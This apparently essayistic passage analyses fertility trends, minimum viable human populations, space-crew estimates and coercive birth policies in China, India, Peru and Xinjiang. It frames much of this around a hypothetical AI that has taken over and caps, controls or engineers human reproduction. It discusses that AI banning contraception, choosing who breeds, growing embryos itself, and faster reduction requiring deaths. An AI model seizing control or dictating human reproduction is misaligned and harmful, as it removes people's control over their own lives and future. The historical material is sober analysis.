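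Parents' influence on family size may also be weakening, at least in France. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that the link between the size of a woman's family and that of her parents halved between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s. Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* also casts doubt on such a recovery, noting that none appeared during the centuries when the ancient Greek and Roman empires declined.

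For the next century or so, the evidence for continued low fertility is better than the evidence for a recovery, but it is a much weaker guide to the next few thousand years. Over that time, a single group could be enough to bring growth back if it kept having large families and most of its children stayed in the group. Arenberg and colleagues show only that such a group need not exist.

### What free childcare and abundance might do

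All these trends come from a world in which parents have to earn a living. A keeper AI could provide housing, schooling and round-the-clock childcare for everyone, and nobody knows how many children people would have then. Even the effect of ordinary government support is uncertain. PRB's *Beyond the Headlines* lists as unknown whether universal, generous help would close the gap between the number of children people intend to have and the number they have.

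Financial incentives have not raised birth rates much so far. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion (about US$5.5 billion) to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year. Aris reports that the country's fertility rate fell from 1.24 a decade ago to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. But parents in Singapore still have to keep their jobs and worry about exams, and no government has offered to take over most of the work of raising a child.

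How abundance would affect fertility depends on why fertility fell. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that the cause is modernity, because a society built around large organisations and formal credentials makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none. If they are right, an AI that made careers and credentials pointless would remove much of the pressure to have small families. They also say that AI could completely change the situation. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) instead suggests that the cause is birth control. Many people took a long time to get real access to it, and an AI that ended paid work would not take that access away.

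Small changes in what people want could also have large effects, because people can only have whole numbers of children. If fertility is 1.8 children per woman and half of all women have one more child than they otherwise would, it rises to 2.3, which is enough to turn slow decline into growth.

The extra children would have to come largely from people who are already parents. In the advanced economies that Geruso and Spears studied, childlessness explains only 38% of the fall in cohort fertility. In many populations, even mothers average too few children to replace the population. Free childcare might persuade some of them to have a third child. But an AI that could make childcare effortless could probably also make life without children very enjoyable, and longer lives would let people put off the decision for decades.

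### When a cap would bind

A cap restricts nobody until the population reaches it. If the AI keeps only ten thousand people and wants no more, the cap applies from the start, and a couple can have a third child only if others have fewer. If it spares all eight billion and gives them a trillionth of the Sun's output, there is room for 40 billion. Even in KC's highest scenario, the population in 2300 is less than half of that.

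An AI would also have plenty of warning. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025), a study of population and climate change, stresses that changes in birth rates take many decades to make much difference to population size. At 1% growth, an AI that did nothing until humans had used half their budget would still have 69 years before the rest ran out. If its only reason to limit births were to save resources, it could let people have as many children as they liked for centuries, and perhaps forever.

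Waiting could make a cap very hard on the people who live under it. If growth returns because large families have outbred small ones, most people alive when the cap starts to limit births will come from the groups that most want children, whereas hardly anyone would notice the same limit today.

A keeper AI that wants humans to exist might instead face a shrinking population. At a steady decline of 1% a year, eight billion people become ten thousand in about 1,360 years, and the last person dies after about 2,300. *Human Extinction* notes that even the UN's medium projection ends at zero people if its fertility rate for 2100 continues. The danger may come well before the population reaches zero. *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) raises the concern that a very small population could be wiped out by a threat that a larger one would survive.

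How soon the AI would have to act depends on how many people it wants and how many it starts with. If it wants eight billion, the population in KC's central scenario would fall below that well before 2300. If it is content with ten thousand and starts with eight billion, it can wait more than a thousand years. If it starts with ten thousand, it has to act almost at once, since a 1% annual decline would halve the population in 69 years.

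Reproductive freedom includes the freedom not to have children, and an AI in this position would have a reason to take that away. Some governments have tried to do so. Romania, for example, banned abortion in 1966 and made modern contraception almost impossible to get. PRB reports that births doubled but soon fell again, while unsafe abortions, maternal deaths and the number of abandoned children rose sharply. According to *Sex, Drugs and Economics*, the policy did not change the number of children women had over their lives. An AI could enforce such a ban far more thoroughly, or it might do without willing parents by growing embryos from stored cells and raising the children itself.

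## The smallest human population that could last

An AI that wants humans to exist, but gains nothing from having more of them, would keep the smallest number that could last. Nobody knows what that number is. Researchers planning space voyages and settlements have estimated it at anywhere from 98 to 44,000 people, and biologists trying to save endangered animals have argued over a similar question since 1980.

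A small population can die out through bad luck, such as an epidemic or a generation with too few girls. It can also decline slowly as its members become more closely related.

### Inbreeding and lost diversity

People carry two copies of almost every gene, one from each parent. Many people have a faulty copy that does them no harm because the other copy works. If two parents are related, both may have inherited the same faulty copy from a shared ancestor, and a child who gets it from both has no working copy. The inbreeding coefficient, F, is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestral copy. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of a brother and sister.

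In a small closed population, everyone eventually becomes related, however carefully people choose their partners. Gene variants also disappear by chance, because some people have no children and others happen not to pass a variant on. Biologists often measure the remaining diversity by heterozygosity, H, the probability that a person's two copies of a gene differ. After t generations it is

H(t) = H(0) · (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

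The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, equal numbers of men and women pair at random, and only chance makes some have more children than others. Real populations usually lose diversity faster than an idealised population of the same size. With Nm fathers and Nf mothers, Ne is 4·Nm·Nf/(Nm + Nf), so if 10 men fathered all the children of 90 women, those 100 parents would have an effective size of 36.

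Over 40 generations, or about 1,200 years, a population with an Ne of 50 keeps about 67% of its diversity, and one with an Ne of 500 keeps about 96%. The share lost equals the average inbreeding coefficient, so after 40 generations at an Ne of 50, the average person would be more inbred than a child of siblings. A population loses half its diversity in about 1.4 × Ne generations, or about 2,100 years at an Ne of 50 and 21,000 years at 500. New mutations slowly replace some of the loss.

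*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space settlement, uses historical death rates to estimate the harm from inbreeding. At an effective population size (Ne) of 400, inbreeding reaches 4.9% after 40 generations, which lowers survival by about 7 to 12% in its model. The same equation gives a 39 to 56% reduction in survival at an Ne of 50. That is probably too pessimistic, since natural selection would remove some of the worst genetic variants and medicine could treat some of the effects.

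### The 50/500 rule

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed what conservationists now call the 50/500 rule. Under this rule, an Ne of 50 is enough to avoid serious harm from inbreeding in the short term, and an Ne of 500 lets a species indefinitely keep its ability to evolve. *Genetics in conservation management* (Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook, 2014) reports that the lower figure was based on the opinion of animal breeders and a little data from domestic and laboratory animals.

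Franklin calculated the higher one. Each generation, mutation adds some heritable variation, Vm, and chance removes 1/(2Ne) of the existing variation, VA, where Ne is the effective population size. The two balance when Ne = VA/(2Vm). If mutation adds a thousandth of the existing variation each generation, Ne is 500.

Frankham and colleagues recommend doubling both numbers. They estimate that five generations at an Ne of 50 would reduce the fitness of wild animals, meaning their success at surviving and reproducing, by 26%. They consider a 10% loss tolerable, so they recommend an Ne of at least 100. For the long term they recommend at least 1,000, because the variants that affect fitness are mostly rare and easily lost. Other geneticists, including Ian Jamieson and Fred Allendorf, still defend the original rule.

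The older figures may suit humans under a keeper AI better. Inbreeding generally does more harm in the wild than in captivity, and people with plenty of food and good medicine would live in very easy conditions. They would also have less need to evolve if the AI kept their surroundings stable. Farm animals already live this way, and *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed* reports that hardly any livestock breed reaches an Ne of 1,000, with the Swedish Mountain breed at around 130.

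Converting Ne into a number of people is difficult. In wild species it averages 10 to 20% of the number of adults, so an Ne of 500 takes 2,500 to 5,000 adults and an Ne of 1,000 takes 5,000 to 10,000. The ratio is low partly because numbers crash in bad years and a few animals have most of the young. A keeper AI could prevent both. If N parents have two children each on average, and V is the variance in how many they have, then

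Ne = (4N − 2)/(V + 2)

If family sizes differ only by chance, V is about 2 and Ne is about N. If everyone has exactly two children, V is zero and Ne is almost 2N. An AI that wanted to keep as few people as possible would therefore have a genetic reason to make every family the same size, besides any wish to save resources.

A minimum viable population is the smallest one with a high chance of lasting for a given time, allowing for accidents as well as inbreeding. Frankham and colleagues suggest using a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, and find that a typical species needs several thousand individuals to meet that standard. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average minimum of 7,316 adults across 102 vertebrate populations. These animals face droughts, predators and disease without help, so a well-protected human population could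 probably be smaller.

### Estimates from space travel

People on a long space voyage would be in much the same position as people under a population cap. They could not leave, nobody could join them, and their ship could hold only a limited number of people.

In the University of Florida's *Distant space travel better conducted as family affair* (2002), the anthropologist John Moore proposed a starting crew of 150 to 180 for a voyage of six to eight generations. He used a program that simulates marriages, births and deaths in small migrating groups. The program could also simulate epidemics and other disasters, but according to Marin's *HERITAGE* (2017), nobody used that feature for space voyages.

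Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, used mainly population genetics formulas to estimate that a voyage of only five generations would need 14,000 to 44,000 people. He recommended 40,000, with an effective population size (Ne) of 23,400. He expected at least one severe catastrophe on the way and wanted about 10,000 people to arrive.

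*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) gives the lowest figure, 98 people. It simulated a 6,300-year journey to the nearest star beyond the Sun 100 times for each crew size, with a disaster that killed 30% of those on board in year 2,500 of the voyage. All the voyages that started with 98 people succeeded, as did about half of those that started with 50.

One estimate of the smallest viable settlement on Mars is based on working time rather than genetics. It compares the time settlers would need for all the tasks of survival with the time they have. Larger groups need less time per person because they can share equipment and specialise, and 110 people would be enough. This limit would not apply if an AI did the work itself.

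| Estimate | Method | Main assumptions | People at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | Simulated families | 200 years, late births, no disasters | 150–180 |
| Smith | Genetic formulas and some simulation | 150 years, a severe catastrophe, about 10,000 people on arrival | 14,000–44,000 |
| Marin and Beluffi | Repeated simulation with random events | 6,300 years, strict rules on births, one disaster | 98 |
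| Mars settlement | Hours needed against hours available | No help from Earth, shared equipment, genetics left out | 110 |

The highest figure is about 450 times the lowest, mostly because the researchers were answering different questions. *World ships* (2020), which Smith and Marin wrote with two colleagues, explains some of their reasoning. Moore knew that hunter-gatherers had lived in small groups for thousands of years, but he did not fully account for how they found partners in other groups. Smith was thinking of a sealed ship with nowhere to flee after a disaster. Marin and Beluffi were looking for the minimum, to save mass.

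Their 98 is also a starting number, not a cap. The simulated ship holds 500, and the crew grows to about 450 before births have to stop. This growth makes a large difference to genetic diversity, because most of the loss comes from staying small for many generations. By the formula for H, the children of 98 unrelated founders keep 99.5% of the diversity of the population the founders came from.

Marin and Beluffi set the runs that produced this figure to allow no inbreeding, but the simulated population cannot have avoided it entirely. A person with no inbreeding seven generations after departure would need 128 different ancestors among the founders, and there were only 98, so the program must have been counting only recent shared ancestors. Marin and Beluffi also left out mutation, natural selection and the random loss of gene variants, so they call 98 a lower limit. If 450 people have an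 Ne of about 225, they lose roughly a third of their diversity over the journey.

Marin's simulations also show that a fixed two-child rule can cause even a large population to die out. Over 200 years, with women limited to two children on average, a crew of 150 shrank to about 56 and a crew of 14,000 to about 6,200. When Marin and Beluffi ran the same rule for longer, the larger crew died out after about 1,300 years. Some people are infertile and others die young, so those who have children need more than two on average to keep the population steady. In an example from *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, 95% of girls reach adulthood and 90% of those women have children, so each mother needs an average of 2.34.

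In *World ships*, Smith and Marin settled on around 4,000 people per ship, living in about eight villages of 500 to 1,000. The villages could quarantine themselves during an epidemic, and people could marry between them at other times. An AI might need fewer people, since it could treat the sick and keep accidents rare. But it might want its humans to last far longer than any voyage. Ten thousand people with an effective population size (Ne) of 5,000 would take about 200,000 years to lose half their genetic diversity, even without new mutations, so there would be little genetic reason to keep more.

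### Who could have children with whom

The smallest estimates all depend on rules about reproduction. Moore wanted the crew to start as young, childless couples and to have children late in the women's fertile years. This would delay overcrowding and slow the loss of genetic diversity by making generations longer. It would also produce children in waves, so that each child had plenty of peers of about the same age. Moore expected everyone to have at least ten possible spouses within three years of their own age.

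Marin and Beluffi allowed births only between the ages of 32 and 40. For each child, the program paired a woman with a man at random, rejecting pairs who were too closely related. When the ship reached 90% of its capacity, nobody could conceive until enough people had died, although women who were already pregnant could give birth. These rules control when people have children, with whom and how many. Anyone whose fertile years fall entirely within a ban on conception has no children.

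Strict birth rules can also cause a population to die out. In the simulation, a crew of 150 that could have children only between ages 35 and 40 eventually died out because too few people were in that age range at any one time. The crew survived when the range was two years wider.

Even without rules, a small population would leave people little choice of partner. If 500 people are spread evenly over an 80-year lifespan, each has only about 22 people of the other sex within three years of their own age. Some of those will be cousins, some will already have partners, and some will not be interested. In a population of 10,000, each person would have about 440 people in that age range. A couple who fell in love in the smaller population might well be too closely related to have children safely.

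Very small populations are also easily disrupted when people change their minds about having children. In another example from *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a thousand people need about 13 births a year to replace themselves. If births fall by a quarter for five years and fertility then recovers completely, births dip again about 20 years later because fewer women are reaching the age to have children. The second dip also happens in large populations, but in a small one a few couples could cause it by waiting to have children.

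### Frozen eggs, sperm and embryos

Stored sperm, eggs and embryos could remove most of the genetic reason for controlling who has children with whom. Marin points out that even a tiny crew could carry enough frozen material to prevent inbreeding altogether. Stored sperm is much simpler to use than stored eggs, which require in vitro fertilisation.

Surprisingly few children would need a donor. Geneticists have a standard formula for a small population that regularly receives genes from a large one:

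F ≈ 1/(4·Ne·m + 1)

Here m is the share of gene copies that come from outside in each generation, and F is the level at which inbreeding settles. Suppose 500 children grow up in each generation, Ne is 250, and stored sperm from unrelated men is used for 20 of the children. Those men supply 20 of the generation's 1,000 gene copies, so m is 0.02 and F settles at about 5%, slightly less than for a child of first cousins. That takes fewer than one donor conception a year. Sperm from 10,000 men, used for one child each, would last 500 generations, or about 15,000 years.

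With a store like this, cousins could marry and use a donor, and most other couples could have their own children. A few couples would have to raise a child related to only one of them. If enough people volunteered to do this, the AI would not have to force anyone.

Nobody has stored human embryos for more than a few decades, so their condition after thousands of years is unknown. An AI with advanced biotechnology might avoid this by making new sperm or editing embryos. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* adds that a frozen store does not replace pregnancy, healthy development or care. Unless the AI took over those, the population would still need enough adults to bear and raise the next generation, and enough spare capacity to survive an accident.

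### Languages and skills

Freezing can preserve genes, but a language or a craft lasts only if people keep learning it. Small societies can keep languages alive for a long time. In Papua New Guinea, many languages have fewer than a thousand speakers. Such languages usually die when the speakers' children switch to a more widely spoken one, which would be less likely in a population with only one language. But people today speak about 7,000 languages, and a population of ten thousand would have fewer than two people for each.

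*World ships* lists dozens of early farming settlements, averaging about 1,100 people each. Many such communities supported themselves for thousands of years, although they had neighbours to trade with and marry.

Tasmania is a closer match to a capped population. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and the few thousand people there survived without outside contact until Europeans arrived. During that time they stopped making bone tools and stopped eating most kinds of fish. Some anthropologists think such a small population had too few experts for others to learn from, so difficult skills gradually disappeared. Others think the Tasmanians gave up practices that were no longer worth the effort.

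Preserving modern skills would take many more people. Rich countries have three or four doctors per thousand people, so a population of ten thousand would have about 35, and none in many specialties. An AI could do the work and teach anyone who wanted to learn, so losing these skills need not kill anyone. But people would then depend on the AI for nearly everything they could not do themselves.

### Getting down to ten thousand

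If the AI spares everyone at the takeover but wants only ten thousand people, it has to reduce the population from 8.2 billion. With one child per woman, each generation is about half the size of the last, so reaching ten thousand takes nearly 20 generations, or about 600 years at 30 years per generation. It would take almost 500 years at Singapore's 2025 rate of 0.87 children per woman, and about 300 years at 0.5 children per woman.

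The AI could reduce the population to ten thousand in roughly a century, but almost nobody would have children. A stationary population of that size with 80-year lifespans has 125 births a year, compared with about 132 million in the world now. If the AI cut births to 125 a year immediately, fewer than one in half a million of the women and girls now young enough to have children would ever give birth after that. The population would then fall as people already alive died, and making it fall faster would require killing people or leaving them to die.

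A gradual decline would do little genetic harm, because a population loses diversity very slowly while it is large. Even ten thousand people chosen at random would carry more than 99.99% of today's heterozygosity. But most rare variants would disappear. A variant that makes up one in a million copies of a gene would have about a 2% chance of being found among them. The final ten thousand might also be far from a random sample, since the AI could decide who had children.

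## How governments have limited births

An AI that capped the human population at ten thousand would have to decide almost every birth. No government has had that much control, but China's has limited family size since the early 1970s. It also aimed to keep the population below 1.2 billion until 2000, which is probably the closest any large country has come to a population cap. The population passed that figure around 1995, and the government now pays people to have children.

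### China before the one-child rule

In 1957 Mao Zedong complained that China planned its output of cloth, furniture and steel but had "no plan for producing humans", and suggested a ministry of birth control. Birth control remained voluntary until about 1970, according to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015). In 1971 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of cutting annual population growth from 2.5% to 1% in cities and 1.5% in the countryside by 1975.

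The slogan of the campaign that followed was "later, longer, fewer". Women in cities had to wait until 25 to marry and men until 27 or 28, while in the countryside the ages were 23 and 25. Couples had to leave at least four years between births and could have at most two children in a city or three in a village.

Local birth planning workers kept a file on every woman of childbearing age. It listed her past births, her contraception and often the dates of her periods, so that the workers could spot an unauthorised pregnancy early. Some factories had quotas for births as well as for goods, and an employee without a birth allotment was not supposed to become pregnant even if she had fewer than two children. If she became pregnant anyway, officials pressed her and her family to agree to an abortion. They also threatened to refuse the baby household registration, or hukou, which it would need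 for ration coupons and schooling.

In China, birth-control procedures rose with each government campaign to limit births. Doctors inserted 14 million intrauterine devices (IUDs) in 1973, up from 6 million two years earlier. In 1979, just before the one-child rule became national, they sterilised 5.3 million women, more than twice as many as in 1978, and performed 7.9 million abortions.

China's total fertility rate fell from almost 6 in 1970 to about 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, one of the fastest declines in history. Whyte and colleagues think coercion was the main cause, though modernisation and better access to contraceptives helped. Couples had much less choice about whether to have another child than about which contraceptive to use. *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) describes the 1970s birth-control campaign as "mild"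 in the sense that couples could choose their method of contraception.

### One child per couple

Mao's successors wanted incomes to grow faster and thought that slowing population growth further would help. Song Jian, a missile scientist with access to computers, gave them an alarming projection that China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050 if women went on having three children each (Goodkind 2017, *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*). The arithmetic was sound, but the projection assumed that fertility would stay constant, although it had just halved in ten years. Song's group also claimed that China's best population in about 2080 would be 700 million or less, and that reaching it would take a fertility rate closer to one child per woman than two.

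Several Chinese provinces began restricting couples to one child in late 1979, and the Communist Party announced the rule nationally in an open letter to its members in September 1980. The rule always had exceptions. Couples could have a second child if their first had a disability, for example, or if both parents were only children. Most ethnic minorities had looser limits.

From 1980 to 1983, officials enforced the rule through what they called "shock drives". They required an IUD after a woman's first birth and sterilisation of one partner after the second, and they ran abortion campaigns aimed at third pregnancies. Families that stopped at one child could get an allowance until the child turned 14 and easier access to schools, jobs and housing. Parents who exceeded their limit could lose 10 to 20% of their wages for 3 to 14 years, and public schools could turn the extra child away.

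The worst year of China's birth limits was 1983, when doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations, 17.8 million IUD insertions and 14.4 million abortions. That is about one operation for every 20 people.

Rural families resisted, partly because they wanted sons. From 1984 the government gradually let most rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl, usually after a gap of several years. They could not have a third, even if the second was also a girl. Since about half of first children are girls, this rule allowed an average of roughly 1.5 children per couple. Jiangsu and Sichuan, two populous provinces, limited almost all couples to one child. If all couples had obeyed their local rules in the late 1990s, nearly two-thirds would have had an only child.

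Despite this, fertility did not fall steadily in the 1980s. The government had relaxed the limits on early marriage in 1980, and many young couples married and had their first child sooner. It was also breaking up the collective farms, which had made it easy for officials to monitor pregnancies and punish families.

China tightened enforcement again in 1991, when a central decree made local leaders personally responsible for the number of births. Officials who missed the target could lose a promotion or their job, however well the local economy was doing. In many provinces, fines rose to two or three times the average annual salary, and parents commonly paid them off over 7 or 14 years. The film director Zhang Yimou later paid more than $1.2 million for two unauthorised births. Fertility fell from 2.2 children per woman in 1990 to about 1.6 in 2000.

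### The dispute over 400 million births

Chinese officials have long said that birth limits prevented 400 million births. The figure grew out of a study that the national birth planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. The study drew a straight line through China's birth rates in 1950 and 1970 and extended it to 1998. It attributed the gap between this line and the actual birth rate, which amounted to 338 million births, to the birth limits.

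Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) report in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* that in 2006 the minister in charge of the commission raised the estimate of prevented births to 400 million. At the time, scholars were pressing for an end to the one-child rule and the commission's future was in doubt. By 2009 officials were counting from 1980 instead of 1970 without changing the total, so the one-child rule got credit for births that the earlier campaign had prevented.

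A straight line was a poor way to forecast China's birth rate in any case, because birth rates were falling in much of the world. Whyte and colleagues compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea. The average birth rate in those countries fell to 22 per thousand people by 1998. The official study assumed that China's would have been 28.4 without limits, or 29% higher. China's economy also grew faster than theirs, so its birth rate would probably have fallen even further than theirs without limits.

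The critics did not estimate how many more people China would have had by their own comparison, so Goodkind did. He projected China's population forward from 1970 using the falling fertility of the same 16 countries. By 2015, the projected population was 520 million larger than the real one. Using Vietnam's fertility instead gave a difference of 360 million, and using India's gave 940 million, though he considered India a less suitable comparison because its people had less education.

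These totals are so large because missing births compound over generations. By 2012, most of the missing births in Goodkind's calculation were children whose mothers had never been born either, and the gap reaches 945 million people by 2060, long after the one-child rule ended.

Goodkind attributes about 400 million of the 520 million to the one-child period. He argues that economic growth cannot explain such low fertility, because China's rate reached 1.5 when its income per person was about $2,900. Taiwan's did not fall that low until 2001, when its income per person was more than $27,000.

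Wang and colleagues replied that no level of income reliably brings fertility down to 1.5, since the countries on Goodkind's list reached it at incomes ranging from $3,000 to $38,000. From the mid-1980s, China's fertility closely followed that of Thailand, which had no coercive limits. They also found that Goodkind's figure of 400 million depended on the assumption that, without the one-child rule, fertility would have jumped from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980. He had compared the rule with no limits at all, but the government would more likely have kept the limits of the 1970s.

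Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, defended a smaller rebound in fertility, to about four children per woman. He argued that couples who had held back from having children in the 1970s would have wanted to catch up. Farmers had also lost the collective's support in old age, so they had a reason to have more children. Few countries have seen such a rebound, but no other country had imposed such limits beforehand.

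To avoid choosing the comparison countries by hand, Gietel-Basten and colleagues used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries that a computer builds to resemble China as closely as possible before a policy begins. Later changes in this average show roughly what would have happened in China without the policy. For the 1970s campaign, the average consisted mainly of India, Jordan and Thailand, and they estimated that the campaign had made China's population 85 million smaller by the end of the decade. For the one-child rule, South Korea made up 75% of the average, and they found no significant effect.

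Goodkind objected that South Korea was in an exceptional economic boom, at least two decades before China's. The analysis also excluded 123 countries because of missing data, and their fertility averaged 4.7 children per woman, compared with 3.6 in the countries that remained. He estimated that if the researchers had kept using the mix of comparison countries from the 1970s campaign after 1979, the whole programme would appear to have reduced today's population by at least 700 million.

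| Estimate | What China is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official study | Its own birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended in a straight line | 338 million fewer births by 1998 |
| Goodkind | Vietnam, which had a milder two-child limit | 360 million fewer people by 2015 |
| Goodkind | 16 countries without compulsory limits | 520 million fewer people by 2015 |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues, 1970s campaign | Mainly India, Jordan and Thailand | 85 million fewer people by about 1980 |
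| Gietel-Basten and colleagues, one-child rule | Mainly South Korea | No significant effect by 2015 |

The critics have a stronger case about the one-child rule than about the programme as a whole. Both sides accept that the 1970s campaign greatly reduced births, which also made later generations smaller. A total effect of several hundred million people is therefore plausible, though 520 million is probably too high because China developed faster than most of the 16 countries. Goodkind's estimate of 400 million for the one-child rule is much less certain, because it depends on what fertility would have been if the government had kept a two-child limit.

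From the 1980s, Yicheng county in China's Shanxi province let couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births widely, and its fertility stayed low. Some critics of the one-child rule took this as proof that the rule was unnecessary. But Yicheng also enforced its limit harshly, and its birth rate had been below the provincial average since the 1940s.

### Missing daughters, hidden children and bereaved parents

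Without interference, about 103 to 107 boys are born for every 100 girls. In China the figure was about 107 in 1980, 110 in 1990, 115 in 2000 and almost 117 in 2010. As ultrasound spread, parents who wanted a son could find out the sex of a fetus and abort a girl. The rural rule made this more tempting, because it allowed a couple whose first child was a daughter only one more chance to have a son.

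It is uncertain how much of this was due to the birth limits. South Korea had no legal limit on family size, but its sex ratio at birth was about as high in 1990. A strong preference for sons can produce the same result wherever people want small families. Goodkind has questioned whether China's limits contributed to sex selection.

Some of the missing girls were alive but unrecorded. Parents hid children from officials or gave them to other families to adopt. After the 1991 decree encouraged penalties for adopters as harsh as those for parents, some parents abandoned their babies instead, usually daughters. Many grew up in state orphanages, and foreign families adopted about 120,000.

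A child whose parents could not pay the fine might have no hukou. *Navigating identity*, a study of Chinese women who grew up in adoptive families, reports that people without a hukou had no access to healthcare, public schooling or marriage registration. China's 2010 census found about 13 million such people, many of them born outside the birth limits. The government ordered officials to register everyone only after it had decided to end the one-child rule.

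Parents who obeyed the rule risked losing their only child when they were too old to have another. They would also lose the support they had expected from that child in old age. The Chinese term for parents who suffer this loss is *shidu*. Gietel-Basten and colleagues put the number of these families in the millions. This is plausible because China has had about 150 million one-child families, and if the parents in just 2% of them outlived their child, that would be 3 million families. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake destroyed many schools, local officials said that parents who had lost their only child could have another, but some of the mothers were no longer able to.

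### From limiting births to encouraging them

By 2011, couples anywhere in China could have a second child if both partners were only children. The government extended this to couples in which one partner was an only child at the end of 2013, and to all couples in 2016. In 2021 it raised the limit to three children and abolished the fines, which left the limit largely unenforced.

Births in China rose by 1.31 million in 2016, then fell by 630,000 in 2017 and by another 2 million in 2018, according to *The Effect of Family Fertility Support Policies on Fertility*. VoxChina's *Why Lifting Birth Quotas Cannot Reverse Fertility Decline* uses a survey of Chinese women to show that the increase came almost entirely from those who already wanted at least two children. Women who wanted one child or none did not change their behaviour.

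China had 7.92 million births and 11.3 million deaths in 2025. Births were down from 14.7 million in 2019. BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) cites an estimate that the fertility rate has fallen below 1.0. The government has introduced cash payments of 3,600 yuan (about $500) per child and cut the cost of preschool. Ford's *China* (DW, 2026) also reports tax breaks for nurseries and matchmaking services, and a 13% tax on contraceptives. Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026) reports 6.8 million marriages in 2025, up 10.8% from the year before, which may bring a small recovery in births.

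China's sex ratio at birth was still 111.5 boys per 100 girls in 2025, only 0.2 lower than in 2024, according to the business outlet Yicai (第一财经, *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多*, 2026). At a ratio of 106, about 190,000 more girls would have been born for the same number of boys. Males outnumber females by 29 million in the whole population, even though women live longer.

Researchers disagree widely about how much of China's low fertility comes from the one-child policy. Whyte and colleagues note that at least 70% of the decline since 1970 happened before the policy began, and they attribute most of the rest to economic development. SCCEI's *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, a brief from Stanford University, summarises a comparison of Han Chinese women, who were subject to the policy, with similar women from minorities, most of whom were exempt. It concludes that the policy explains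 only some of the drop. At the other extreme, Goodkind thinks that Chinese mothers would have averaged half a child more over the previous 25 years without harsh enforcement. Adding half a child to today's rate of about one would still leave it far below replacement fertility.

China's one-child rule may still be lowering births by having changed how many children people want. Chen and Gietel-Basten (2025), in *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*, compared urban Chinese people born shortly before and after the rule began in 1980. Those born just after it began were about 10 percentage points more likely to be only children, and their ideal family size was 0.06 to 0.10 children smaller. If the whole difference in ideals came from growing up without siblings, being an only child lowered a person's ideal by about 0.6 children.

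As a check, they repeated the comparison among people who had siblings and found no drop in 1980. This supports their explanation, although the effect was no longer significant in 3 of the 11 versions of the analysis under a stricter statistical test. Their result applies to people born around 1980 and concerns the number of children they considered ideal, which is often more than people have. Guo and Yi (2026) also list lasting one-child norms among the obstacles to raising births.

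### India's emergency and Peru's quotas

India's most coercive sterilisation drive was brief. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, suspending many civil liberties, and her son Sanjay made sterilisation one of his main causes. The central government set targets, and state governments competed to exceed them. Some states withheld teachers' pay until the teachers had brought in enough people for surgery. Others required a sterilisation certificate for permits, loans or housing. In November 1976 police surrounded Uttawar, a mostly Muslim village near Delhi, and took away hundreds of men. Doctors then sterilised many of them.

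Doctors in India performed more than 8 million sterilisations in the year to March 1977, about three times as many as in the year before and nearly twice the official target. About three-quarters of the patients were men. A government inquiry later linked more than 1,700 deaths to the operations in those two years.

Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. Her Congress party did not win a single seat in Uttar Pradesh or Bihar, two northern states where the drive had been intense. Sterilisation was among voters' most prominent grievances, which also included press censorship and the jailing of opponents. Sterilisations fell below a million the next year. Later governments avoided pressing men to have vasectomies, so the burden shifted to women, who now account for nearly all sterilisations. India's fertility rate has since fallen to about two children per woman without another national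 drive of that kind.

In Peru, President Alberto Fujimori's government expanded sterilisation in the second half of the 1990s as part of an anti-poverty programme. Peru's ombudsman counted about 272,000 operations on women and 22,000 on men between 1996 and 2001. Many patients were poor, rural, Indigenous women who spoke Quechua and little Spanish. Some had asked for the operation, but others said health workers had threatened them, offered them food, or operated on them while they were in hospital for something else.

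Health workers in Peru's sterilisation programme under President Alberto Fujimori had quotas to meet, and some feared losing their jobs if they fell short. In 1998 Mamérita Mestanza, a mother of seven, died after a sterilisation she had agreed to under repeated pressure from health workers. Fujimori denied having a policy of forced sterilisation, and his supporters blamed individual doctors. The quotas make that defence hard to accept, though they don't show how many of the women would have chosen the operation freely.

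### Births in Xinjiang

China's one-child rule was less strict for minorities than for the Han majority. In 2017 the government of Xinjiang, a far-western region with a large Muslim Uyghur population, set the same limit for Han and minority couples, two children in cities and three in the countryside, and began enforcing it much more strictly. It was also detaining very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, and leaked records list having too many children as a reason for some of the detentions.

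Xinjiang's birth rate fell from about 16 per thousand people in 2017 to about 8 in 2019, while the national rate fell by about a sixth. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office reported that doctors in Xinjiang had performed 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people in 2018, compared with 32 in China as a whole. It found credible indications that officials had used coercion. Former detainees and other women described forced IUD insertions, sterilisations and abortions.

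China denies forcing anyone and rejects some governments' charge of genocide. It says the law now treats all ethnic groups equally, and births fell because people were marrying later and religious extremism had lost its influence. It also points out that the Uyghur population grew by 25% between 2010 and 2018. But most of those years came before the crackdown, so that growth is weak evidence about what happened afterwards. Later marriage can lower births, but it would not explain why sterilisations were more than seven times as common as elsewhere.

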